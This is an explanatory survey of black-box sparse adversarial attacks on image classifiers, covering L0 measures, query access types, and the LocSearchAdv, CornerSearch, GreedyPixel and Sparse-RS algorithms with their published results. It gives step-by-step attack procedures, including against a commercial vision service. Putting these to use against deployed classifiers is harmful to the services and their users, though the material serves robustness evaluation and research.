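# Black-box sparse adversarial attacks by random and local search

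## What a sparse query-based attack is and how it is measured

A sparse adversarial attack makes an image classifier err by changing a small number of pixels, each by as much as the attacker likes, while the rest of the image stays as it was. In the black-box version the attacker cannot look inside the model. They submit altered images, read the answers, and use the answers to decide which pixels to alter next. Most methods of this kind are forms of local or random search: try a change, keep it if the answer moved the right way, try another. (The one-pixel attack, which looks for a single fatal pixel by differential evolution, is an early relative.)

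A sparse attack can succeed by changing very few pixels. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) shows a photograph of a traffic light that a model classified as a street sign after the attack changed 78 of its 50,176 pixels. The attack had access only to the model's predicted class.

A classifier here is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, returns a score $f_r(x)$ for each class $r$, and predicts the class with the highest score. An image is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in greyscale and three (red, green, blue) in colour. Papers on these attacks often use three datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes, 32 by 32), and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, usually resized to 224 by 224). An adversarial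 example is an altered image $x'$ that the model misclassifies, although it classified the original correctly and a person would still see the same thing in both.

### Counting the changes

The L0 distance between two images is the number of positions at which they differ. For a grey image with $d$ pixels, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}[x'_i \neq x_i],$$

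where the bracket is 1 if pixel $i$ has changed and 0 if it has not. For a colour image they use

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}[x'_{ij} \neq x_{ij}],$$

with $j$ running over the three colour channels. Because of the maximum, a pixel counts once, whether one of its channels has changed or all three.

Neither formula includes the size of a change. Turning a pixel from black to white counts the same as shifting it by one shade, so an attacker working under an L0 limit has no reason to keep each change small. Many attacks therefore try only corner values, the eight colours whose red, green and blue are each at 0 or 1. The better-known "dense" attacks may change every pixel but must keep the changes small, either in total or at each point.

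The support is the set of positions an attack has changed. The pixel budget, $k$, is the largest number of pixels the attack may change. Sparsity is the share of positions changed so, somewhat confusingly, a lower sparsity means fewer changes.

Some papers apply the limit $k$ to single colour values instead of whole pixels. A limit of 50 pixels lets the attacker alter up to 150 colour values, provided they all sit in the same 50 pixels. A limit of 50 colour values allows only 50, spread over 17 to 50 pixels. The second limit is stricter, because every image that satisfies it also satisfies the first, but not vice versa. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tests random search under both limits and calls them "not directly comparable". Its results show that confusing the two can badly mislead a reader about a model's robustness. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier with $k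 = 50$, the error rate under attack was 95.8% when counting pixels and 88.8% when counting colour values. The gap was much larger on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist changes of small total size, where $k = 24$ gave 81.0% and 38.3%.

Sparsity solves part of the problem. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, define it as the number of changed colour values divided by the total number of colour values in the image. If an attack always changes all three channels of a pixel together, this equals the share of pixels changed. A 224 by 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values, so a sparsity of 0.001 is about 150 colour values, or 50 whole pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same sparsity is about one pixel. The two shares differ when an attack changes channels separately. For example, changing one colour value in each of 150 pixels of the larger image still gives a sparsity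 of about 0.001, but it changes about 0.003 of the pixels.

Researchers study this constraint because some attackers can alter only a few features. Croce and colleagues give malware detection and text as examples where the domain limits modifications. In images, the altered pixels are usually visible but the content remains recognizable. Croce and Hein compare the effect to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen, though scattered single pixels look more like a failing sensor than a sticker. The constraint also makes it hard to use standard gradient methods, which follow the slope of the model's scores in small steps. The choice of which pixels to change is discrete. If two altered images each have 50 changed pixels, with none in common, their average has 100 and exceeds a budget of 50, so the straight path between them leaves the allowed set. Changing a pixel from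 black to white is also a large step, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to its effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, partway through a search, the correlation between the gradient's predicted effect of adding one pixel and the actual effect was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine public CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

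### What the attacker gets back

Suppose the attacker changes one pixel in a photograph of a minibus. The figures below are invented, but the answers have the usual form.

| Access | Answer for the original | Answer after one pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All scores, the model's weights, and a gradient with one slope for each of 150,528 colour values | New scores and a new gradient |
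| Score-based | minibus 0.62, trolleybus 0.25, warplane 0.01, … | minibus 0.57, trolleybus 0.31, warplane 0.01, … |
| Label-only | minibus | minibus |

A white-box attacker can work out in advance which pixels look promising. A score-based attacker has to query the model, but can tell from the change in scores whether altering a pixel helped. A label-only attacker learns only whether the change was enough to alter the label. The two black-box searches therefore tend to run in opposite directions. With scores, the attacker can start near the original image and work towards an error. With labels alone, the known sparse methods start from an image the model already misclassifies and restore original pixels for as long as the wrong label holds.

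*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty black-box attacks, calls label-only attacks "decision based"; another common name is "hard-label". Its score-based group includes attacks that read probabilities and attacks that read logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The survey also describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses gradients to attack it, and hopes the errors carry over to the target model. These attacks depend on a different kind of knowledge and are not covered below.

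Real services do not always fit these categories. *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some classes, in a list whose length varied with the image. The scores were neither probabilities nor logits. "Black-box" describes only the information the attack uses, and researchers often run black-box attacks on models whose weights they have, because a search without gradients can find errors that a gradient attack misses.

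### Goals and kinds of search

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns $x'$ any class other than the true class $y$, so that $\arg\max_r f_r(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack must make the model predict one chosen class $t$, so that $\arg\max_r f_r(x') = t$. Targeted attacks need more pixels, more queries or both, because only one class counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999. In one example from Vo and colleagues (2024), a targeted attack changed 80 pixels to make a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classify a minibus as a warplane. The same change of class took 220 pixels against a Vision Transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

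Attacks differ, too, in what they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack takes $k$ as given and looks for any misclassified image within it:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_0 \leq k,$$

where $\|x' - x\|_0$ is the L0 distance and $L$ is a loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to the error the attacker wants. Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack, the method of Vo and colleagues (2024), are of this kind. A minimum-change attack turns the problem around:

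$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_r f_r(x') \neq y.$$

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch and the label-only SparseEvo of Vo and colleagues (2022) both try to change as few pixels as possible. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so the attacks return the sparsest change they find.

A fixed-budget attack records only whether it succeeded on each image, while a minimum-change attack records how many pixels it changed. Croce and colleagues use the whole budget from the first step because they expect larger changes to cause an error sooner, so a success at $k = 50$ does not mean that the image needed 50 changed pixels. Vo and colleagues (2022) summarise the counts from minimum-change attacks by the median sparsity, which a few very high counts cannot distort, and by the share of images on which the attack got below a given sparsity. One run therefore gives a whole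 curve of success against sparsity, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every $k$. A comparison at a single $k$ probably favours the fixed-budget attack run at that $k$, since the minimum-change attack may have used queries to reduce the number of changed pixels in images that were already within the limit.

For the loss, untargeted attacks commonly use the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest other score:

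$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{r \neq y} f_r(x').$$

The minibus photograph starts at 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37 and drops to 0.57 − 0.31 = 0.26 after the one-pixel change. Below zero, another class has overtaken the true one and the model has misclassified the image. For targeted attacks Croce and colleagues switch to the cross-entropy of the target class,

$$-f_t(x') + \log \sum_r e^{f_r(x')},$$

with logits as the scores. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $t$, and it falls whenever the target gains ground, whichever class is in the lead. A label-only attacker can compute neither loss.

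### Measures of success

A query consists of submitting one image to the model and receiving one answer. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may make on one image, and if it runs out before the model makes a mistake, the attack has failed on that image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending models against score-based attacks, points out that a single new candidate may require several queries, so an attack can complete fewer iterations than its budget suggests. Budgets in the thousands or low tens of thousands are typical. Vo and colleagues (2022) give the practical reasons for keeping them low: an attack that needs fewer queries is easier to repeat at scale, and a long series of nearly identical images may look like fraud to whoever runs the service.

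The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. Papers define success differently. Mahmood and Rathbun separate three conditions: the model gives the wrong class, the attack stayed within a query limit, and the altered image lies within a set distance of the original. Few of the attacks they survey enforce all three. They list CornerSearch as enforcing only the first, with success rates above 97% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A high rate is not much of an achievement when an attack can change any number of pixels, so the number it changed is more informative.

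Robust error is the model's error rate over all test images after the attack, including those it got wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy is the remainder. If a model's ordinary accuracy is $a$ and the success rate is $s$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = a(1 - s), \qquad \text{robust error} = 1 - a(1 - s).$$

A model with 76% ordinary accuracy that faces an attack with a 90% success rate has a robust accuracy of 7.6% and a robust error of 92.4%. The distinction between success rate and robust error matters most for defended models, because the defence often lowers ordinary accuracy. Vo and colleagues (2024) report an "accuracy" of 88.4% under attack, at about 20 changed pixels, for an ImageNet model with an ordinary accuracy of only 57.9%. The accuracy under attack is higher because they tested the model on 500 images that it had classified correctly before the attack. It corresponds to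 a success rate of 11.6% and, if those images are representative, to a robust accuracy of about 51%.

The robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by submitting the image to the model, but a failure shows only that the search found nothing within its budget. Evaluators therefore combine attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes the current standard for pixel budgets, sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two gradient-based attacks and Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

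## Experiments that minimise changed pixels: greedy local search and CornerSearch

Early experiments with black-box sparse attacks measured how few pixels had to change before a model misclassified an image, and gave little attention to the number of queries. The experimenters ran the models on their own machines, where another thousand queries took very little computation.

### Overwriting pixels at random

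Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began by testing pixels at random. They overwrote one pixel with a strong value, submitted the image and checked the label, then restored the pixel and picked another. They called a pixel "critical" if overwriting it alone caused an error. The share of trials that hit a critical pixel is an unbiased estimate of the share of such pixels in the image.

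The test used half as many random picks as the image has pixels, which is 512 for a CIFAR-10 image. If 1% of the pixels are critical, 512 picks have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one pixel is critical, they miss it about 60% of the time. The test is therefore a good way to estimate the share of critical pixels, but it can't reliably show that an image has none.

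The overwriting rule is a problem because it can produce colour values outside the valid range. Image classifiers usually work on normalised images, whose colour values lie within about three units of zero, on either side, instead of between 0 and 1. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan kept the sign of each colour value in the chosen pixel and set its size to a number $p$, for which they tried 1, 5, 10 and 100. On CIFAR-10 with $p = 100$, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical. But no camera or image file can produce a normalised value of 100. The network's first layer still multiplies that value by its weights, and the result can outweigh the contributions of the surrounding pixels, so the 80% figure reflects how the network processes out-of-range values more than how it responds to real images.

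The paper acknowledges the flaw. It also reports single-pixel errors at $p = 1$, where an automobile was classified as a truck and a cat as a dog. These errors are better evidence, though critical pixels were less common at low values of $p$.

MNIST and STL-10 (photographs of 96 by 96 pixels) had fewer critical pixels than CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that most of an MNIST image is background, and that one pixel probably matters less in a larger photograph. For ImageNet, the attack overwrote 50 random pixels at a time, with up to 5,000 random sets per image, and errors again became easier to cause as $p$ grew.

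### LocSearchAdv, step by step

Their second attack, LocSearchAdv, keeps the image within the valid range and chooses its pixels with more care. It is score-based, but it needs only the probability of the true class and the predicted label, not the whole list of scores. A round goes like this:

1. Take a set of candidate positions. In the first round these are a random 10% of the pixels, which makes 102 on CIFAR-10 and 5,017 on ImageNet.
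2. Overwrite each candidate on its own, using the $p$ rule from the random test. Submit the image, note the probability of the true class, and restore the pixel.
3. Pick the five pixels whose overwriting lowered that probability most.
4. Change those five for good, by a gentler rule. Multiply each colour value by 3/2. If the result is above the upper bound, subtract the full width of the range; if it is below the lower bound, add the full width.
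5. Submit the new image and stop if the label is wrong.
6. Otherwise draw a square around each of the five pixels, reaching five pixels in every direction. The positions inside the squares are the next round's candidates.

The attack runs for at most 150 rounds and so changes at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it excludes that pixel from the next 30 rounds so that the search does not keep altering the same few sensitive pixels.

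Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call the rule in step 4 cyclic because values that leave the range at one end come back in at the other. If the range is −2 to 2, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6, a barely noticeable change. A bright value of 1.6 becomes 2.4, which is too high, so the rule subtracts 4 to give a dark value of −1.6. The result always lies within the range, which fixes the flaw in the random test.

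With this repair, the change that the attack scores in step 2 differs from the one it makes in step 4. In step 2 the pixel can still take an impossible value because nothing restricts $p$, which the attack raises when the model stays confident and lowers when the true-class probability drops below about 0.3. The attack also tests the five pixels one at a time but then changes them together. It never checks that a round has lowered the true-class probability, so a round can raise it and the search will continue from there. The attack assumes that pixels that matter under a large change also matter under a smaller one.

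A comparison with saliency maps, which rank pixels by the size of the model's gradient at the original image, gives some indirect support for this. The top tenth of the map contained more than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv changed, where chance would give 10%. The search therefore recovers part of what a gradient would show. More than half of the changed pixels lay outside the top tenth, which is unsurprising because the gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of a large change.

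The paper's pseudo-code also contradicts its text. The pseudo-code sorts the candidates by true-class probability in descending order and takes the first five, which are the pixels whose overwriting did the least damage. According to the text, it should take the ones that did the most. The high success rates suggest that the experiments used the right order, but anyone who implements the pseudo-code as printed will build a much weaker attack. We can't check the order in the original program, because Croce and Hein report that neither the code nor the models were available for their comparison.

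### What LocSearchAdv costs and what it achieved

The paper's results give running times in seconds and no query counts, but the settings fix an upper limit. The authors count each square as 10 by 10, so five squares hold at most 500 candidates. The first round tests a tenth of the $n$ pixels, the other 149 rounds test up to 500 candidates each, and every round ends with one query to check the new image:

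$$0.1\,n + 149 \times 500 + 150.$$

This gives a limit of 74,752 queries on CIFAR-10 and 79,667 on ImageNet. If a square that reaches five pixels in every direction is counted as 11 by 11, the limits rise to about 90,400 and 95,300. Either way, the limits for the two datasets are close, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels, because image size matters only in the first round. Overlapping squares and early success reduce the actual number of queries. On CIFAR-10 the average successful attack changed about 38 pixels, which takes roughly eight rounds and implies at most about 3,600 queries.

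The results below are a selection. Only the first three networks use batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the values passing through the network. "Gradient baseline" is the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that computes one gradient and moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, according to the gradient's sign.

| Dataset and network | Error before attack | Error after LocSearchAdv | Share of pixels changed | Error after gradient baseline |
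|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 11.62% | 97.51% | 3.16% | 11.62% |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 2.24% | 1.65% |
| STL-10, VGG | 43.91% | 59.38% | 1.09% | 91.36% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 0.55% | 85.05% |

The attack worked almost every time on small images but much less often on larger ones. The error rates on larger images overstate its success, because the models were already making many mistakes. VGG-19 classified 53.6% of the ImageNet images correctly before the attack and 27.93% after it, so LocSearchAdv caused errors on only 48% of the images that VGG-19 had classified correctly. The corresponding figure for the STL-10 network is 28%. The cap of 750 pixels probably contributed, since it allows the attack to change 73% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 8% of an STL-10 image and 1.5%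 of an ImageNet one. The reported share of changed pixels is an average over successful attacks only, so the 0.55% for VGG-19 excludes the half of the images on which the attack failed.

The authors concluded that LocSearchAdv was more effective than the gradient method despite having less access to the network. The comparison is weak because the baseline, the fast gradient sign method, takes only a single step. It produced no errors on the batch-normalised VGG networks, which the authors attributed to batch normalisation's regularising effect. To me, total failure against an undefended network suggests an unsuitable baseline more than it suggests robustness. Without batch normalisation, the fast gradient sign method reached 93.67% on the CIFAR-10 Network-in-Network model, against 97.89% for LocSearchAdv, and it clearly outperformed LocSearchAdv on STL-10.

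The two methods also work under different constraints, since one attack is sparse and the other dense. Mahmood and Rathbun argue that success rates are comparable only when the attacks are under the same constraint. A gradient attack that picks out a few sensitive pixels already existed in 2016 and would have been a fairer comparison.

In one smaller experiment, the attack had to push the true class out of the top four predictions instead of just first place. On CIFAR-10, the error by that standard rose from 1.84% to 60.00%, and successful attacks changed 7.27% of the pixels. In another, retraining networks on images that LocSearchAdv had produced made new attacks by the same method only 1 to 2% less effective on average.

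### CornerSearch: test every pixel first

LocSearchAdv first tests a tenth of the image and then searches near the pixels it selected there. CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein introduced three years later, starts by testing every pixel. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight corner values and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This takes $8d$ queries for a colour image with $d$ pixels, or $2d$ for a greyscale image, where the only extremes are black and white. If any of these one-pixel changes causes a misclassification, the attack stops.

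Otherwise it ranks the changes. For each wrong class $r$, it sorts them by

$$f_r(z) - f_c(z),$$

where $z$ is the image after a one-pixel change and $c$ is the class the model predicted for the original. The changes at the top of the list for "truck" are those that bring the model closest to answering "truck". One further list ranks the changes by their effect on whichever wrong class is closest. A ten-class model thus gives ten lists, nine aimed at particular classes and one at any error. The lists require no extra queries, because every answer in the sweep contains the scores of all the classes.

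The second phase combines changes. To build a candidate with $k$ altered pixels, CornerSearch draws $k$ entries from the top $N$ of one list and applies them all to the original image. The chance of drawing the entry at rank $i$ is

$$P(Z=i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}.$$

Croce and Hein used $N = 100$ on the small datasets, so the first entry has a probability of 199/10,000, or 1.99%, and the hundredth has 1/10,000, or 0.01%. The top ten together have 19%, and the top fifty have 75%. The rule is equivalent to drawing two ranks independently at random from 1 to 100 and keeping the better one.

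The attack starts with $k = 2$, draws 1,000 candidates from each list, and moves on to $k = 3$ if none of them causes an error. It keeps increasing $k$ up to a maximum, which was 50 pixels in the main experiments. Because $k$ increases by one each time, the first success is the sparsest the sampling has found.

### Why not simply take the best pixel each time?

A purely greedy attack would apply the best one-pixel change, sweep the image again, apply the next best, and so on. Croce and Hein object that this would take too many queries, because every added pixel would need a new sweep. Changing 50 pixels in an ImageNet picture would take about 20 million queries. They also object that a greedy search cannot undo a bad early choice.

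Here is an invented case. A model's margin on an image is 0.15, so the attack has to lower it by more than that. Three one-pixel changes are available, and their effects do not simply add up:

| Changes applied | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.08 |
| C | 0.07 |
| A and B | 0.11 |
| A and C | 0.12 |
| B and C | 0.20 |

The greedy search picks A first because A is best alone. Its best second pixel is C, which brings the fall to 0.12, so it needs a third. Because it keeps A, it cannot try the pair that works, B and C, on its own. CornerSearch builds every candidate from the original image, so a failed draw uses one query and does not affect the next. If B and C rank 2 and 3 in a list of 100, each two-pixel draw has about a 0.08% chance of picking exactly that pair, and 1,000 draws have about a 54% chance of picking it at least once. Because the candidates are independent,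 the attacker can also send them to the model in large batches.

Drawing candidates independently also has a drawback, because CornerSearch does not use failed candidates to guide later sampling. Even if half the candidates with a certain pair of pixels nearly succeed, it does not draw that pair more often. The lists also record only the effect of each change alone. Two changes that are harmless separately but cause a misclassification together will probably not reach the top 100, and sampling then cannot combine them. Finally, the lists rank combinations of pixel and colour, so one sensitive pixel can fill up to eight of the 100 places.

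### The price of the sweep

The sweep takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on ImageNet. The number of queries used for sampling is less clear. As printed, the algorithm draws 1,000 candidates for each of ten lists at every value of $k$. That is 10,000 queries per step on CIFAR-10, so an attack that continues to 50 pixels would use 498,192 in total, including the sweep.

Croce and colleagues, who include both inventors of CornerSearch, later gave much lower figures, starting with "more than 17,000" queries for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they cut the sampling to 200 candidates per class, which adds 200,000 queries to the sweep for a total of about 600,000. These figures count one round of sampling in total, not one for each $k$. The original paper's run times fit the printed algorithm better. The sweep needs only 1,568 queries for an MNIST image, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 number, yet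 the attack took 9.8 seconds per image on MNIST and 3.6 on CIFAR-10. MNIST images needed more changed pixels, so the extra time was probably spent sampling at higher values of $k$.

On either count, an attacker limited to 10,000 queries per ImageNet picture cannot use the method, since the sweep alone takes forty times that many. It also suits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. When Croce and colleagues allowed CornerSearch to change 150 pixels and make about 450,000 queries to get ImageNet models to predict a particular class, it succeeded on 3% of images with one network and 2% with another. They tested 100 images per network, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the attack clearly failed on most images.

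### How few pixels it needed

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Network-in-Network models with batch normalisation. They ran the Pointwise attack, a label-only method that works backwards from a misclassified image, with ten restarts.

| | LocSearchAdv | Pointwise | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: success rate | 91.39% | 92.35% | 97.38% |
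| MNIST: mean pixels | 17.56 | 8.82 | 9.21 |
| MNIST: median pixels | not available | 8 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 97.32% | 100% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10: mean pixels | 38.4 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-10: median pixels | not available | 3 | 2 |

A median of two pixels means that the attack succeeded on half of the CIFAR-10 images by changing at most 0.2% of their pixels. Chance had little effect on the result. Over ten runs, the medians stayed the same and the success rates varied by little more than 0.1 percentage points.

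The comparison with the Pointwise attack is the more reliable of the two because both attacks were tested on the same trained models. The margin at the median is one pixel on each dataset. On MNIST the Pointwise attack has the lower mean, but it failed on more images, and failing on hard images lowers an attack's mean because only successes are counted.

The LocSearchAdv figures come from the 2016 paper because there was no code to run. They are for the same architecture with different weights, and they don't include medians. On CIFAR-10, LocSearchAdv changes 38.4 pixels and CornerSearch 2.75. The different weights cannot explain so large a gap, but not all of it reflects a better search. LocSearchAdv changes five pixels at a time, so it cannot find errors that need only one or two. It never restores a pixel that turned out to be unnecessary, and its cyclic rule often makes a mild change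 where CornerSearch uses an extreme colour.

CornerSearch tests every one-pixel change to a corner value. When it reports two pixels, no such change would have worked, although changing one pixel to an intermediate colour might have. It doesn't test every two-pixel change, which would mean trying about 33.5 million combinations on a CIFAR-10 image and about 81 billion on an ImageNet image. A count of seven or fifty is therefore only an upper limit on the number of pixels needed.

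There is less evidence for larger images. Croce and Hein tested CornerSearch on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. Broad classes make the attack harder, since mistaking one breed of dog for another no longer counts as an error. With a limit of 1,000 changed pixels, the attack succeeded on 93.26% of 89 correctly classified images. It changed a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176 and a mean of 106.7. The mean is about twice the median because a few images needed several hundred pixels. The attack took an average of 953 seconds per image.

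Changing two pixels out of 1,024 can have a large effect because the changes spread and grow as they pass through the network. In a CIFAR-10 network, an average of 0.21% of the inputs were altered, but 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer changed, and by larger amounts.

### Hiding the changes

A pixel at a corner value tends to stand out, like a bright green dot on a grey road. Croce and Hein therefore built a second version, σ-CornerSearch, which limits each change according to the pixel's surroundings. For every pixel $i$ and colour channel $j$, it computes the standard deviation of three values in a row (the pixel and its two neighbours) and of three values in a column. It takes the smaller of the two and then the square root:

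$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}_{ij}, \sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\}}.$$

The attack may then multiply the colour value by a factor between $1 - \kappa\sigma_{ij}$ and $1 + \kappa\sigma_{ij}$, where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and was 0.4 for CIFAR-10. For example, if a value of 0.5 has neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 in its row and 0.3 and 0.7 in its column, the row sets the limit because it varies less, and the value can move to anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.56. In a clear sky, where the neighbours are equal, the limit is zero and the pixel cannot change. The limit is also zero along a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge, because the colour is constant in one of the two directions. All three channels move up or down together, so the pixel gets brighter or darker while its hue stays roughly the same.

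For each pixel, the search tries the two ends of the permitted range instead of eight corner values, so the sweep over a colour image takes a quarter as many trials. It then ranks and samples as before.

Hiding the changes made the attack much less successful. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, plain CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels, while the hidden version reduced it only to 52.4% with a limit of 100. On MNIST, the plain version reduced it to 9.2% with a limit of 15 pixels, and the hidden version to 80.4% with a limit of 50. Given the models' accuracy without an attack, the hidden version caused new errors on roughly 41% of the CIFAR-10 images and 19% of the MNIST images.

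One of the paper's illustrations shows that the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of visibility. Plain CornerSearch changed 0.04% of a photograph, about 20 pixels, and the dots are obvious. The hidden version changed 2.7% of the same photograph, about 1,350 pixels, but the result looks untouched. The paper supports its claim that people cannot perceive the changes with examples like this, which readers must judge for themselves, and reports no tests with viewers.

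### GreedyPixel: one pixel at a time again

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the greedy search that CornerSearch avoided, and makes it practical by visiting the pixels in a fixed order. The order comes from a surrogate, a different model whose weights the attacker has. The attack computes the gradient of the margin loss on the surrogate, sums its absolute values over each pixel's three colour channels, and puts the pixels with the largest sums first.

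The attack uses the surrogate's gradient only to order the pixels, then works down the list with queries to the real target. At each pixel it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the red, green and blue values by a set amount. It keeps the best of the eight if that lowers the target's margin loss, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. It stops as soon as the label changes.

One GreedyPixel pass over the image takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 and 401,408 on ImageNet, the same number as CornerSearch's sweep. But CornerSearch tests each change on the original image before combining any, while GreedyPixel keeps each useful change immediately and often succeeds long before the pass ends.

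After one full pass, a single-pixel change may still lower the loss, although Wang and colleagues state that none can. Each choice was the best one when the attack made it, but later changes can alter the effect of earlier ones, as with A, B and C above. Only a pass in which the attack accepts no change would prove their claim. The loss is, however, guaranteed never to rise. Wang and colleagues also suggest, based on their experiments, that repeated passes come close to the best possible solution, but this is not guaranteed.

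GreedyPixel gets most of its strength from testing pixels one by one, and taking the pixel order from a surrogate helps only modestly. With changes limited to 4/255 per colour value and a budget of 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 60.0% of ImageNet pictures with the surrogate's order and 54.9% with a random order. An order from the target's own gradient, which a black-box attacker cannot have, raised the rate to 86.1%. On CIFAR-10 all three orders reached 100%, and the surrogate reduced the average number of queries from 2,220 to 1,997.

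In experiments with no limit on the size of each change, the GreedyPixel paper compares its method with BruSLeAttack, the fixed-budget method that Vo and colleagues published in 2024. It also reports a study in which thirty people judged which altered images were indistinguishable from the originals. GreedyPixel uses eight queries for each pixel it visits, so dividing its query count by eight gives the number of pixels visited, which is an upper limit on the number changed.

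| | CIFAR-10, BruSLeAttack | CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel | ImageNet, BruSLeAttack | ImageNet, GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | at most 10 | about 40 visited | at most 50 | about 122 visited |
| Success rate | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Average queries | 367 | 318 | 913 | 980 |
| Images judged indistinguishable | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

In the GreedyPixel paper's example images, BruSLeAttack changed fewer pixels, but the changes were easier to see. The paper attributes this to GreedyPixel working mainly on edges and textures, where the eye misses small disturbances, because its surrogates were trained to resist attacks and such models respond to those features. The random-order test supports this only mildly. On LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference for which lower is better, the surrogate's order scored 0.0002 and the random order 0.0004 on ImageNet, but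 the random order scored slightly better on CIFAR-10. That test used the small 4/255 changes, so placement may matter more when the changes are large.

In this comparison, BruSLeAttack would rank first by pixel count and GreedyPixel by visibility. Pixel count also doesn't measure how many queries the search takes. CornerSearch needs a median of only two pixels on CIFAR-10, but it uses 8,192 queries on the sweep before it tries its first pair. GreedyPixel may change twenty times as many pixels, but it finished after 318 queries on average.

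## Experiments under a fixed pixel budget: random search in Sparse-RS

LocSearchAdv, CornerSearch and GreedyPixel determine how many pixels to change during the attack. Sparse-RS takes a pixel budget $k$ as given and is designed to use as few queries as possible. In the main ImageNet tests by Croce and colleagues, its median query count was between 25 and 150, depending on the network and the budget, compared with 401,408 queries for CornerSearch's opening sweep alone.

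### Random search

Random search minimises a function without using its gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, trace the method to Rastrigin in 1963. Each step proposes a random change to the current point and evaluates the function at the result. If the value has fallen, the search moves to the new point. If not, it stays where it was and proposes something else. For an image $x^{(i)}$ and a loss $L$, one step is

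$$\delta \sim \mathcal{D}(x^{(i)}), \qquad x^{(i+1)} = \arg\min_{z \in \{x^{(i)},\; x^{(i)}+\delta\}} L(z),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the rule for drawing proposals.

The loss never rises, because the current image is always one of the two options. Every proposal builds on the best image so far, so small gains add up. Random sampling, which draws a new image from scratch each time, does not use earlier queries. Random search can still get stuck if no change that $\mathcal{D}$ can propose lowers the loss.

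Random search handles difficult constraints such as a pixel budget well, because it only needs a way to sample images that already satisfy them. A gradient step tends to change every pixel a little, so a gradient-based attack then has to cut the result back to $k$ pixels.

Square Attack uses random search for dense attacks, in which every pixel may change slightly. It recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the margin loss falls, and tries smaller squares as the search continues. Sparse-RS, by largely the same researchers, applies random search to attacks that may change only a fixed number of pixels. Both attacks use the loss but not its gradient, so a defence that merely makes the gradient useless does not stop them.

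### The Sparse-RS loop

For an untargeted attack with a budget of $k$ pixels, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose $k$ positions at random and give each a random corner value. Submit the image and record its margin loss. This is the first query.
2. Choose a fraction $\alpha$ of the changed positions at random and restore their original colours.
3. Choose the same number of unchanged positions at random and give each a random corner value.
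4. Submit the new image. If its loss is below the recorded one, keep the image and record the new loss. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Stop if the recorded loss is below zero or the query budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 exchange equal numbers of pixels, so the support always has $k$ positions. A pixel that stays in the support keeps its colour, so the search can recolour it only by dropping it in one accepted update and bringing it back in a later one. To limit the number of individual colour values changed, Croce and colleagues treat the image as a grey one with three times as many pixels and run the same loop.

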